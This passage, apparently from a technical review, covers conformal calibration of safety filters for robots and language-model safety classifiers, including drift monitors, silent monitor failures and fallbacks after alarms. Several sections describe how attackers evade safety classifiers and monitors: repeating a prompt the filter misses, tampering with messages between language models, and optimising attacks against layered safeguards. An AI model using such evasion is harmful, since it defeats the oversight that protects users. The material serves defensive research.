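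*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design that reacts to shifts without treating them as failures. One version uses conformal quantiles to switch between controllers, for example from a fast one to a safe one, and another gives the quantile to a learned policy as an extra input. In tests on simulated driving and a real four-legged robot, the approach outperformed five alternatives. It responds once its observations have changed, whereas UNISafe plans ahead to avoid unfamiliar states. The earlier approach is less likely to stall in harmless new surroundings, but it needs a safe controller that still works there.

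### Filters on the inputs and outputs of language models

Companies place safety classifiers around language models to block harmful requests and answers. These classifiers do the same job as a robot's filter, and their thresholds also depend on calibration data. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a monitor could use the classifier's scores alone to detect a change in the prompts.

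The experiment used 800 test streams, one for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift (including paraphrased requests, mixed languages and deliberate attacks), 20 random seeds and two window sizes. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference and raised an alarm if the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeded a threshold. Leong set the threshold by simulation, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

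The monitor succeeded in 86.8 percent of the 800 streams, meaning that it raised an alarm after the shift and none on a matching stream without a shift. It eventually raised an alarm in every stream, so the failures were all false alarms. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averages for each classifier and shift pair ranged from 24 to 94 prompts, and a shift that was easy to detect with one classifier could be hard to detect with another.

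These figures come from an easy version of the problem. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the monitor could detect the change in content even if the classifier's accuracy had not dropped. Ordinary variation in harmless traffic was harder to handle. When Leong tested one classifier on harmless traffic from several sources, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6 percent.

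After an alarm, a second component reweighted the calibration examples to try to restore 90 percent coverage, meaning that the classifier's prediction set contains the correct label for 90 percent of prompts. The weights came from a simple model that learned to distinguish old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal representation, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every calibration example then received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect.

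Leong repaired this for two classifiers by reducing the representation to 32 dimensions. On a collection of real attempts to bypass safety rules, coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69.0 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. But the calibration examples were all harmless and the shifted ones all harmful, which is more than a covariate shift. Leong also did not measure how often the classifiers kept both labels. A classifier that always keeps both has perfect coverage but is useless, so the higher coverage does not show that the filter worked well again.

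A monitor can also raise no alarms because it has stopped working. Some companies use reasoning models as monitors, and these may reach their output limit before giving a score. When Leong limited three such models to 16 tokens (short pieces of text), none produced a valid score in 100 attempts. Software that records an empty answer as a default score hides this failure, so a missing score should count as an alarm.

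### When an adversary chooses the inputs

An adversary who has seen the filter can choose an input that the filter will misjudge. That input's score always exceeds the margin, so it is not exchangeable with the calibration scores. Suppose calibration correctly shows that a classifier misses one harmful prompt in a thousand. An attacker who finds one such prompt and sends it repeatedly succeeds every time. More calibration data would make the estimate of the miss rate more precise but would not stop this attack.

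Calibration data may contain no sign that the conformal guarantee will fail. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that the guarantee fails, even with sound calibration data, when an adversary interferes with the messages exchanged within a group of language models but leaves the original inputs unchanged.

Monitoring the scores may not help either, because a successful attack makes a harmful input score like a harmless one. When Leong tested inputs designed to deceive one classifier, that classifier's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier that the attacker had not targeted disagreed strongly with the first on 37 of the 49 attacked inputs that the first scored as safe. This protection weakens once the attacker accounts for the second classifier. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly optimised attacks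 against the deployed system and broken defences that had seemed robust to a fixed set of attacks.

A designer can still obtain a guarantee by assuming limits on what the adversary can do. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which covers filters for AI agents that use software tools, gives a guarantee that holds only if the adversary's influence stays within a declared bound. The allowance ρ works similarly if attackers send at most a fraction ρ of the traffic. But with α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the filter can keep 90 percent coverage over all traffic even if every attack succeeds. Engineers usually care about the success rate of attacks, which a guarantee averaged over all users does not limit.

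### What an alarm must trigger

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses conformal martingales to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. For a safety filter, an alarm from such a test means that the evidence for the current margin is no longer reliable, so the filter should immediately stop using that margin and hand control to a fallback until engineers have recalibrated the filter.

The fallback needs its own justification under the new conditions. The warehouse robot's backup policy is an emergency stop, and an alarm based on overruns suggests that emergency stops have become longer. If the robot kept driving at full speed, it would still be relying on a stopping distance that may no longer hold. A speed limit can be based on a physical bound that the shift does not affect. If the engineers know that no floor in the building reduces braking deceleration below 0.5 metres per second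 squared, a robot limited to 0.5 metres per second always stops within 25 centimetres. A robot moving faster than the limit when the alarm sounds must also be able to slow down safely under the new conditions.

Learned fallbacks are harder to justify. UNISafe trains its backup policy inside the same world model whose errors it is meant to guard against. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance appears, and they recommend a separate monitor for the whole system. Cao and Bansal add that the calibration runs may not include recovery actions, in which case the filter's interventions break exchangeability. Engineers should therefore record runs in which the fallback takes over, including some under altered conditions, before relying on it.

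An automatic response to a false alarm can also do damage. In the forecasting experiments by Han and colleagues, an alarm made the model reset part of its memory and temporarily learn faster. Some of the responses tested acted too often on clean data or allowed the forecasts to diverge. A robot that slows down after a false alarm loses only time, but a language-model filter that sends every prompt to human reviewers may overwhelm them, and an attacker could set off alarms to cause this.

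To return to normal operation, the robot's engineers need to record emergency stops on the polished floor at normal speeds. Stops recorded under the speed limit will be short and come from a different policy, so a run of them does not justify lifting the limit. The engineers could close part of the warehouse and record 29 stops there from the usual mix of speeds and loads, which is enough for a new two-level margin with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. They should then restart the monitor with these stops as its reference, because keeping the 99 old ones would set off the alarm again.
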